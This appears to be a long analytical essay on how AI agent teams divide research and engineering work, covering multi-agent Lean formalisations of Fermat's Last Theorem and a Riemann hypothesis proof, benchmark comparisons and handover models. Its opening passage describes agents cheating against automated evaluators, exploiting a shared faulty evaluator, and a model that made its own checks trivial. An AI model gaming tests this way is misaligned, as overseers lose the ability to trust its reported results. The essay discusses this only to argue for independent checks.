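Even rare cheating matters when a project has many pieces and only a program judges them. Suppose a project has 20 pieces and an agent has an independent 1% chance of cheating on each. The chance that it cheats on at least one is about 18%. This rises to 56% if the rate of cheating is 4% per piece, and to 81% if it is 8%. A good evaluator would catch some of the cheating. But the pieces may share one faulty evaluator, and an agent that finds the fault once could exploit it on all of them. Undetected cheating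 on one piece carries into the finished product, just as an undetected mistake in one of Hora's subassemblies carries into the watch. The people in charge therefore need a check that the agents cannot see or influence, as well as a test of the assembled whole.

A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it checks only part of what mathematicians want. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, applies Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that solving a problem also includes explaining the solution, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the field's standard theory. Because a program can verify a proof that nobody understands, a community that rewarded only verified proofs could end up with many such proofs.

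### Who writes the evaluator?

In AlphaEvolve, the user usually supplies the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but most of their problems came from the mathematical literature, where people had already spent years deciding which quantity was worth improving. Even so, Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results, and that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The compiler project also inherited much of its evaluator, since GCC and large collections of tests already existed. Carlini still put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, while the agents wrote the compiler.

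Agents can also write evaluators, but somebody has to judge those evaluators. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model that wrote both a program and its checks learned under ordinary training to make the checks trivial. *Janus* (2026) develops an evaluator and an algorithm together, for scientific and engineering tasks in which trustworthy feedback is scarce and expensive. A cheaper evaluator can screen most candidates, but only the expensive measurement can show whether that evaluator is reliable.

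Simon's account of the architect fits writing an evaluator better than it fits the search that follows. People thought to require that a cleaned signal be as long as the original, or that a schedule include all the work, only after a program produced a result that didn't meet the requirement. The same can happen in pure mathematics. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) mentions an allegation that one AI disproof is invalid because the system used an object that the conjecture excludes. In that case the missing condition was already part of the conjecture, and a careful reader could restore it. The client of an original house has no such text, and may discover what the test should have been only after moving in.

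## How have large formal proofs been divided among AI agents?

In Lean, the exact statement of a lemma serves as its interface. Others can use the lemma without seeing its proof, just as programmers can use one of Parnas's modules without knowing the design decisions inside it. A proof divided this way fits Simon's picture of parts that affect one another only through a summary more closely than most engineering projects do.

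A theorem that Hao Huang published in 2019 shows how little the authors of separate lemmas need to share. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, use it as their running example. For an ordinary cube, it says that any five of the eight corners include one with edges to at least two of the others. (Four corners can avoid one another completely.) For a cube in n dimensions, any set of more than half the corners includes one with at least √n neighbours in the set. The proof uses three lemmas about eigenvalues, a list of numbers that mathematicians can calculate from a matrix. For the ordinary cube, they are:

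1. A certain 8 × 8 matrix, which records the cube's edges, has the eigenvalue √3 four times and −√3 four times.
2. If we keep only five rows of this matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the fourth largest of the original.
3. At least one of the five corners has as many neighbours among the five as that largest eigenvalue, or more.

The fourth largest eigenvalue is √3, or about 1.7, so some corner has at least two neighbours. Anyone can check this last step without seeing a proof of the lemmas, and three people could prove the lemmas at the same time.

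### Fixed statements and separate files

Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, stores each statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement after the platform accepts it. As with Lean's "sorry", a proof may rely on lemmas that nobody has proved yet, and other agents can prove these lemmas or split them further. When the last unproved lemma under a theorem is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

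Chen and colleagues explain why the simpler arrangement, in which all the agents fill gaps in one shared set of files, works badly with many agents. When someone changes a file, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed and all the statements are the same. Agents who edit the same files also get in each other's way. The files in these projects are therefore not nearly decomposable, even though the mathematics is. Some large projects deal with this by passing every change through a single queue, which limits how fast the whole project can go.

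Fixing the statements doesn't guarantee that they are compatible or true. Two agents may state the same lemma in incompatible forms, so that neither can use the other's work. A statement may also be false. In the formalisation of Huang's theorem, one agent planned a proof around a lemma that another agent then disproved. The lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

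People therefore check a small core of each project: the goal, the definitions and a list of milestone lemmas. Agents can add any other lemmas without approval. A badly chosen lemma may waste their time, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof of the goal. At a car company, by contrast, a badly chosen bolt pattern can end up in the finished car.

Agents also need a way to decide which lemmas to work on. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban tried a simulated market for a project in algebraic topology. Agents proposed lemmas, offered bounties for proofs, and competed to collect the bounties. This arrangement might have appealed to Foss, who thought Simon rated organisations too highly compared with markets.

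### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had already divided the problem. A solution to the equation would produce an unusual curve, and Kenneth Ribet had shown that this curve could not have a technical property called modularity, which connects curves with another kind of mathematical object. Wiles had to prove that the curve would be modular, so that no solution could exist. He could rely on Ribet's theorem without working through its proof again.

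In August 2026, dozens of agents based on Anthropic's model Claude formalised a simplified version of Wiles's proof in 11 days. They produced about six billion output tokens (the units of text a model writes) and 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic, which released the proof in September. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem used. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics.

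The agents built on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics already checked in Lean, and on two earlier projects about Fermat's Last Theorem, one of them led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. On the Xena blog, in *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. Another team had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes, so together the two proofs cover every odd prime exponent.

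Several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from the laboratory at Columbia University, adds that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Still, these attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated text, so some of the work survived, as Hora's did when the phone rang.

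The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me. A shared graph linked each statement to the smaller statements under it, so an agent could look up which statements were still open instead of remembering the whole project. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also made compiling faster. Anthropic does not report a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

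The graph was probably more useful than a fixed timetable would have been, because the agents were bad at judging how long a piece would take. A statement can be a clear interface between pieces without showing how much work its proof will need. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with extracts from the agents' reasoning, has several examples. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and they finished it that evening. Another step, also estimated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Estimates could also be too low. An agent had labelled one lemma as a few days' work, but its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which had been estimated to take months.

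Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case. Another agent calculated the same case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof.

Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements directly under it, so the team still had to check that the proofs fit together. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, and the whole proof passed. This also rules out circular reasoning, in which two lemmas rely on each other and both look proved. The lemmas shared only exact statements, unlike the modules of Intel's Itanium chip.

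### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

In November, a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the experiment.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
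| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The November agents started with much more help from people who knew how the first proof had gone. They received:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the definitions used in those statements
- 47 lemmas already proved in the September project.

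The experiment therefore mainly tests how agents work within a known division of the proof. The statements and definitions served as design rules, and somebody had already shown that they led to a proof. The September agents had to write most of their own statements and definitions, and sometimes got them wrong. The 28.7 hours also leave out the 11 days spent finding out which milestones would work, just as Simon left out the time Hora spent designing his subassemblies.

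The agents still had to divide the work much further. The September proof used about 500 theorems for each of the 60 statements, so even a much shorter proof would need many smaller lemmas. One agent was the lead, and the other 999 were helpers that were supposed to get work from it. At one minute per helper, the lead would have needed more than 16 hours to reach each of them once. But the agents could also claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work in a shared database. Much of the coordination probably happened through the database, although the formal hierarchy had a single lead.

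The number of agents explains only part of the speed. The work took about a ninth of the time and a third of the tokens, so the team wrote about three times as fast as the September team. Because it had at least ten times as many agents, the average agent wrote more slowly, perhaps because many were waiting for lemmas from others or for Lean to finish compiling. The two teams also used different models, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of a better model, a larger team and a good starting plan.

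Martin also describes how agents working on independent lemmas were still connected through the hardware they shared. In earlier trials, 100 agents ran on one computer, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the large run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

### Why was the first proof so long?

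When proofs are hidden, an agent may not notice a small lemma inside another agent's proof that would be useful. The 29,511 theorems in the September proof were visible on the platform, but the proof files also contained about 533,000 smaller lemmas for local use. After the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the result. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of all the lines in those files were exact copies of material elsewhere, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

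Copying cannot explain most of the difference in length between the two proofs. Of the 13.5 million lines Claude counted, about three million were automatically generated. Removing those and all the exact copies would leave roughly eight million, still about four times as many as in the November proof. The remaining difference may come from lemmas that different agents proved in slightly different forms, from more direct arguments, or from a stronger model. The November agents also merged their work into one shared branch, which may have helped them reuse one another's lemmas. These explanations are inferences from the counts, and nobody has yet tested them by comparing the proofs line by line.

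Duplication is sometimes worth accepting. An agent that proves a small lemma again avoids searching thousands of files for it, and no other agent has to wait. But duplication makes the proof harder to maintain later. Anthropic reports that moving to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib changed 7,620 of the proof files, 5,672 of which needed individual repair. The files hardly depended on one another, but they all depended on the same library, so one update affected a quarter of them.

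The agents also saved work by proving only what Fermat's theorem required. Their versions of the theorems of Ribet, Mazur and others cover special cases, whereas the preference in Mathlib is for general statements that everyone can use. The next project may therefore have to prove a different special case. Claude judged that people could use the September files as a reference for writing parts of Mathlib, but should not simply copy them in.

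### The Riemann hypothesis

The November Fermat team knew from the start which milestones would lead to a proof. Nobody had such a list for the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that July, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof existed only as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

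In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Searching for a proof is much harder to divide than formalising one, because an agent cannot claim a lemma that nobody has thought of, and for 167 years mathematicians did not know which lemmas would be enough.

Large teams can still take part in a search for ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents that solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by finding that their solutions can "blow up". But the number of agents does not show whether they divided the problem or made thousands of attempts at the whole of it. Writing a proof and looking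 for one can also overlap. Anthropic says that Claude often formalises parts of a new result while it is still working on the rest, apparently to test its ideas. Some of the work may therefore be divisible before anyone has the complete argument.

The work of checking the Riemann proof was easy to divide because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, so nobody had to argue about what the code was supposed to prove. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several separately written programs checked the proof itself. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked every file. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized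 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a second program checked all 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations that the results depend on and found no errors.

For comparison, mathematicians needed months to verify Wiles's 129-page proof, and his first version, from 1993, contained an error (Bailey 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Part of the difference is that human referees have to understand the argument, while Rubinstein's programs only had to apply fixed rules to each declaration in turn.

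On 25 November, a version of only about 76,000 lines appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one as well. The first version may have contained a great deal of duplication, since its 175,187 files averaged fewer than 100 lines each, which suggests many small, separate tasks. Duplication is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average line would then have had to appear, in some form, more than 200 times. Much of the original was probably unnecessary for the final result, or took a longer route than it needed to.

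The long version was still useful because, once Lean had accepted it, anyone could try to shorten it by removing or replacing one part at a time and checking that the rest still worked. Shortening a proof this way is a much better structured problem than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### What can mathematicians learn from these proofs?

Buzzard compiled the September proof of Fermat's theorem himself and called it correct, but wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and as far as he could see the agents had faithfully followed the early literature. He was still excited, because if agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, they may soon check new papers as they appear and find out whether older results rely on things that were "known to the experts" but that nobody wrote down.

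The Riemann proof is different because it contains new mathematics, which people now have to extract from the code. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems but reduces the main inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves the main inequality, but to understand why it holds, a reader has to follow the argument across many of the interfaces that let a program check it piece by piece.

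The people who built these systems do not treat the code as an explanation. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand. The agents in the September project wrote notes as they worked, but the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and the released proof leaves them out. Prove2Me requires a description in ordinary language with every statement and proof. These descriptions help a reader understand individual lemmas, but not necessarily why the whole argument is structured as it is.

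Buzzard's own project on Fermat's theorem is funded until 2029, and he does not think the agents have made it pointless. He is following a more modern proof and adding general definitions to Mathlib that other mathematicians can use. He has promised a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to write one.

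## When do AI systems gain from splitting research and engineering tasks?

The teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean divided the work into thousands of lemmas, but nobody tested how far a single agent would get with the same number of tokens. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a team did well because it divided the work or because it used more tokens. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a team's score by the best score one agent can reach with the same resources, and counting only a ratio above 1 as a gain from working together.

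### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of task, model and team design, with the same tools and instructions throughout. They compared five designs:

- *Single:* one agent does everything.
- *Independent:* three agents work without contact, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
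- *Centralised:* a coordinator gives subtasks to three agents, then checks and combines their results.
- *Decentralised:* three agents debate their answers over several rounds until they agree.
- *Hybrid:* a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now more than a year old, on six sets of tasks. The table gives the average success rate across the models.

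| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralised) | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralised) | +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralised) | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) | +2% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | −39% |

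The table slightly overstates the teams' performance because it shows the best of four designs, chosen after the results were known. The software and command-line figures come from only 20 tasks each, so their small differences mean little.

Each finance question might take a junior analyst half an hour. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, and ran out of steps before it had found enough information. With a coordinator, one agent researched the regulatory news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the business. Simon would have expected teams to do well on these questions, because an analyst can study a company's revenue, costs and market separately and then combine the conclusions. All four team designs did well, and even the independent agents improved on the single agent by 57%.

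Simon would also have expected teams to do badly at crafting, because each move depends on what the previous move left on the grid. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting them. A team with a central coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left the third to do the actual work. Success fell to 0.282 for teams with a coordinator and to 0.170 for teams of independent agents.

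But a three-move task would be a poor one to divide even if its moves were independent. Simon's watchmaker example explains this better than coupling does. If the phone rarely rings, Tempus, who builds without subassemblies, finishes most of his watches anyway, and subassemblies would only add the work of joining them. Kim and colleagues' most robust result is similar: teams seldom helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The single agent was above that level on crafting and below it on finance, so these two cases cannot separate the effect of coupling from the effect of the single agent's success rate. Office tasks are an exception, since the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent whose success rate was already high.

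The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design. But across all six sets of tasks, the centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent with only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Some of the finance gain may therefore have come from the extra tokens. The losses at crafting would then be more striking, because they occurred despite the larger budget.

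### How well do task features predict the better design?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with inputs that included the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as messages per turn. On combinations they had held back from the fitting, the formula explained 37% of the variation in success. It picked the best of the five designs 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula that used only the model's ability.

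The held-back combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, so the formula had already been fitted to teams' results on similar work. When Kim and colleagues used it to select a design for three newer models on the web tasks, the result was the hybrid design for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Kim and colleagues also found it hard to predict success rates on a set of tasks that they had not used to fit the formula. The measures of coordination added little, since a version of the formula with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36% of the variation.

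None of the inputs measures coupling. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score that took account of how far the steps had to follow a fixed order. Finance scored 0.407 and crafting 0.419, although using teams greatly improved results in finance and greatly worsened them in crafting. The score also depended partly on how much the teams had lost in the experiment, so it could not have been used to predict the results. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to finance being decomposable and crafting not. That agrees with Simon, but they worked it out by reading the agents' records after the runs. A fairer test of Simon would measure coupling before the runs, for example by changing two parts of a task together and checking whether the combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, as a searcher can on an NK landscape.

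They also fitted a curve that predicts nearly three times as many turns with six agents as with three, and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. This limit applies when the budget is small and fixed. The November Fermat team had 1,000 agents, but each wrote about two million tokens on average, over 400 times the budget for a whole trial in this study.

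### Long contexts and handovers

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare two kinds of mistakes: the extra ones a single agent makes because of its long context, and those that result when a fresh agent has to start from a summary. Some researchers have argued that a team should never beat a single agent with the same information and budget, because the summaries that agents pass one another can lose information but cannot add any, and a single agent doesn't need them. This argument assumes that the single agent uses a long context as well as a short one, as Anchan and Sen point out, but real models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up.

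They measure the cost of a step as −ln(chance of success), so that the costs of successive steps add up. A cost of 0.02 is roughly a 2% chance of failure. In their example, agents check a ledger one transaction at a time, with these illustrative figures:

- The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400.
- A step costs 0.002, plus 0.000005 for every token in the context.
- A fresh agent starts with the instructions and a 300-token summary.
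- Each handover costs 0.02.

Suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. It always works with 1,700 tokens, while a single agent has 1,400 at the first transaction and 41,000 at the hundredth. With L transactions, the single agent's extra cost, averaged over the L − 1 steps that would follow a handover, is 0.001L − 0.0015. Splitting wins if this is more than the cost of a handover:

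0.001L − 0.0015 > 0.02, or L > 21.5.

One agent should therefore check ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents should check longer ones. If a model's accuracy did not depend on the length of its context, handovers could only reduce accuracy, and one agent would always do at least as well as a chain.

The chain does better still if each agent handles several transactions. The best number is about √(2 × risk of error per handover / growth in risk per step) = √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5. Hora's best subassembly size, √(2/p), has the same form because he faces the same trade-off. With these figures, the chance of checking the whole ledger without a mistake is:

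| Transactions | One agent | New agent after each | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen expect the range in which one agent is better to widen as models get better at handling long contexts. If each token in the context did half as much harm, a chain that hands over after every transaction would start to outperform one agent at 42 transactions instead of 22. But better models may also write better summaries. If each handover did half as much harm, the crossover would fall to 12 transactions, and nothing in the calculation shows which harm will shrink faster. People may also give better models longer ledgers.

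Anchan and Sen tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some ledger entries released or reversed an amount from three to twelve transactions earlier, identifying it only by number. A new agent could handle these entries only if the previous agent's note included the amount. Anchan and Sen ran a single agent and tested handovers separately, then calculated from the results that a chain of agents handing over every five transactions would outperform a single agent from about ten transactions on.

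The chain did outperform the single agent at all three ledger lengths Anchan and Sen tried. With 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right 64% of the time and the single agent 49%. With 50, they were right 18% and 4% of the time, and with 100, 10% and zero. On a related measure that left out fees, the forecasts of the chain's success rate were within nine percentage points of the results. However, all three lengths were well past the point where the chain was predicted to overtake the single agent, so the experiment did not test whether one agent does better on short ledgers. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after the runs were complete, and their estimate of the handover cost was too uncertain to rule out zero.

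Simon's account of limited attention would suggest this result. The balance and the open entries are a good summary of everything that came before, so a solver with limited attention loses little by starting afresh. The effect of a long context also depends on what the work requires. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with irrelevant text. With 63,000 tokens, the model made about as many arithmetic mistakes as with 100, but it left out the requested answer line a quarter of the time.

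Anchan and Sen also describe a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the gain depended heavily on how the task was divided. The task was to work out several investors' results from long tables of prices. The investors were independent of one another, but each one's transactions had to be handled in order. When an expert divided the work by investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost rose by about 16%. Automated systems for organising agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task and cost two to five times as much as the undivided approach. The task is close to an ideal case for Simon, with strong links inside each part and almost none between parts, but it took an expert to draw the boundaries. The expert's division barely helped the older GPT-4o, whose score went from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it could not do the individual pieces reliably either.

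### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually failed once there were more than five or six disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the puzzle with 20 disks by giving every move to a separate agent. MAKER gave each agent the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the last move. The agent returned the next move and the new positions, which MAKER passed to the next agent.

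MAKER asked for several answers to each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system that takes a single answer per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If agents vote on each move until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Voting takes much more computation when each agent handles many moves, because long answers rarely agree exactly. At the same error rate, splitting the task into pieces of 10,000 moves would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as splitting it into single moves.

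Voting works only if the agents make different mistakes. If just 1% of the mistakes were common to every answer, about ten of the million moves would go wrong however many votes MAKER collected. To reduce this risk, MAKER threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which were often signs that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution, produced with GPT-4.1 mini, had no mistakes.

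MAKER resembles the third watchmaker, whose unfinished watch holds together after every part is added. The positions of the disks contain everything the next agent needs, so each move leaves a stable intermediate form and a handover loses nothing. By Simon's argument, such a task should be divisible among agents, and MAKER did divide it, even though the moves must follow a strict order. A fixed order alone therefore does not explain why teams failed at crafting. The crafting teams divided a very short task by role, so several agents had to track the same few moves, whereas MAKER divided a very long task into successive moves, with only one in progress at a time.

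But Meyerson and colleagues deliberately included the strategy in every prompt, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. Given the strategy, each move is a tiny well-structured problem, and a short computer program could solve the whole puzzle. MAKER provides good evidence that agents can carry out a very long plan in small pieces, but no evidence that they can find the plan or the pieces. In research, finding them often takes most of the effort, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

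In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split the problem of multiplying large numbers and had others vote on the proposals. They call the results promising but leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

### Using constraints to choose the division

Suppose Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free all day. An assistant who books Charlie for the afternoon leaves no time for Bob, so the meetings are coupled. In *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use constraints like these to decide how to divide a task.

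A problem can be drawn as a graph in which each unknown is a point and a line joins two points if the same condition involves both. A standard algorithm then sorts the points into overlapping groups so that every condition fits inside at least one group, keeping the largest group as small as it can. The treewidth is the size of the largest group in the best possible division, minus one. It measures how much of the problem a solver has to consider at once. If twelve choices form a chain in which each affects only the next, the groups can be choices 1 and 2, choices 2 and 3, and so on, and the treewidth is 1. If every choice affects every other, all twelve must go in one group and the treewidth is 11.

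Marengo and Dosi had found that nobody can cut such a chain into independent pieces, because every cut breaks a link. Overlapping groups avoid breaking a link, since choice 2 belongs to both of its groups. But the groups have to agree on the choices they share, so separate teams would still need to talk to their neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on logic puzzles told as stories. Instead of being given every condition at each step, the model was given only the group of conditions that contained a current mistake. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% with Llama 3 70B. On questions that required searching a database, dividing the tables in a similar way led to 56.1% correct answers, compared with 50.7% for a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning.

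There was a gain when strongly linked unknowns were kept together, as Simon would have predicted. However, Zhou and colleagues did not try groups of the same size with the boundaries in the wrong places, so some or all of the gain may have come from showing the model fewer conditions at a time, which could help even with a bad division. On the NK landscape with three pairs of choices, grouping the choices into the wrong pairs did no better than treating them singly. A similar comparison here would show how much the boundaries matter.

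The method also needs someone to state all the conditions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impossible because a question is ambiguous or the context is vague, and that an ordinary program could solve their logic puzzles directly. The method therefore works best on problems people have already structured. Simon's architect could not use it to design an original house, because an architect thinks of many of the conditions only while designing it.

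### Choosing experiments and running them

Another possible boundary in research is between deciding what to try and trying it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this boundary to measure how well models choose experiments. The model under test acts as a researcher, which designs an experiment, reads the outcome and decides what to do next. A coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The evaluation has eight open-ended tasks of the kind that occur in AI development.

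Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. A model counts as twice as good if it reaches the same score using half as much computing for experiments. They evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026.

In this arrangement, a model directs experiments without running them. Simon's theory suggests that this should be possible whenever a report can summarise what happened in a run. It also suggests that the arrangement could fail when something odd happens during a run and the coding agent does not think it worth reporting. The researcher may then never learn of it, just as the floor team learns nothing about vibration from a report on the seat's weight. Testing these predictions would require comparing brief reports with full access to the runs, which *TasteVal* does not do.

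Jaffe and Sherburn's study cannot show whether splitting the work is better than leaving it whole, because they did not have the same model both design and run the experiments. They wanted to separate the two skills, and using a fixed coding agent does that well. The experiments still run in sequence, since the researcher needs one result before choosing the next experiment. Adding more researchers might therefore save little time, unless they could pursue different ideas in parallel.

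Jaffe and Sherburn also give the model its research problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing the choice of problem in *TASTE*, a separate test despite the similar name, in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between people. Simon would have expected this choice to be harder to hand over, because there is no definite test of a good research problem. The result points that way, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out all the proposals to see which were more useful.

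### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds on a project if judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, and no more than about 21% for the other models in its table.

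This is strong evidence that agents can now complete many long and varied pieces of work, but very weak evidence about splitting, because the score does not measure how an agent organised the project. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be acceptable, and the agent succeeds or fails at each one independently. A success rate of 83.2% per part would give a score of about 2.5%, and a rate of 95.7% would give about 41%. Greater reliability on each part could therefore account for the whole increase, even if agents divided projects as before. The increase could also have come from agents keeping a longer project in mind or dividing it better.

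The rise in the index fits Simon's optimism in 1973 about what programs could eventually do with ill-structured problems. The scores don't show whether programs work through these problems as he described, as a series of small problems. Researchers could find out more by giving the same model the same projects twice with equal budgets, once whole and once in pieces that separate agents complete from written briefs. They would also need to record who wrote the briefs, since a person who divides a project well may already have done the hardest part of it.

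## Is the world nearly decomposable, or do we notice only the parts that are?

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems and tasks that somebody had already managed to divide. Simon recognised this problem in 1962, when he wrote that important complex systems that are not hierarchical, if there are any, may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. We may understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it may look hierarchical because we fail to notice the rest. Simon did not try to settle which explanation was right, but he thought the first was at least half the truth and might not be all of it.

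### How common should we expect such systems to be?

Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among those we can imagine. His example is a building with eight cubicles, in rooms of three, two and three. There are 280 ways to group eight cubicles into rooms of these sizes. Each grouping requires all seven links within rooms to be strong and all 21 links between rooms to be weak. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 28 links was strong or weak, the chance of getting such a building would be 280/2^28, or about one in a million.

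Natural systems don't form at random, so this doesn't mean that nearly decomposable systems are rare. But we still need to explain why they are common or, if they only seem common, why we notice them more often than other systems.

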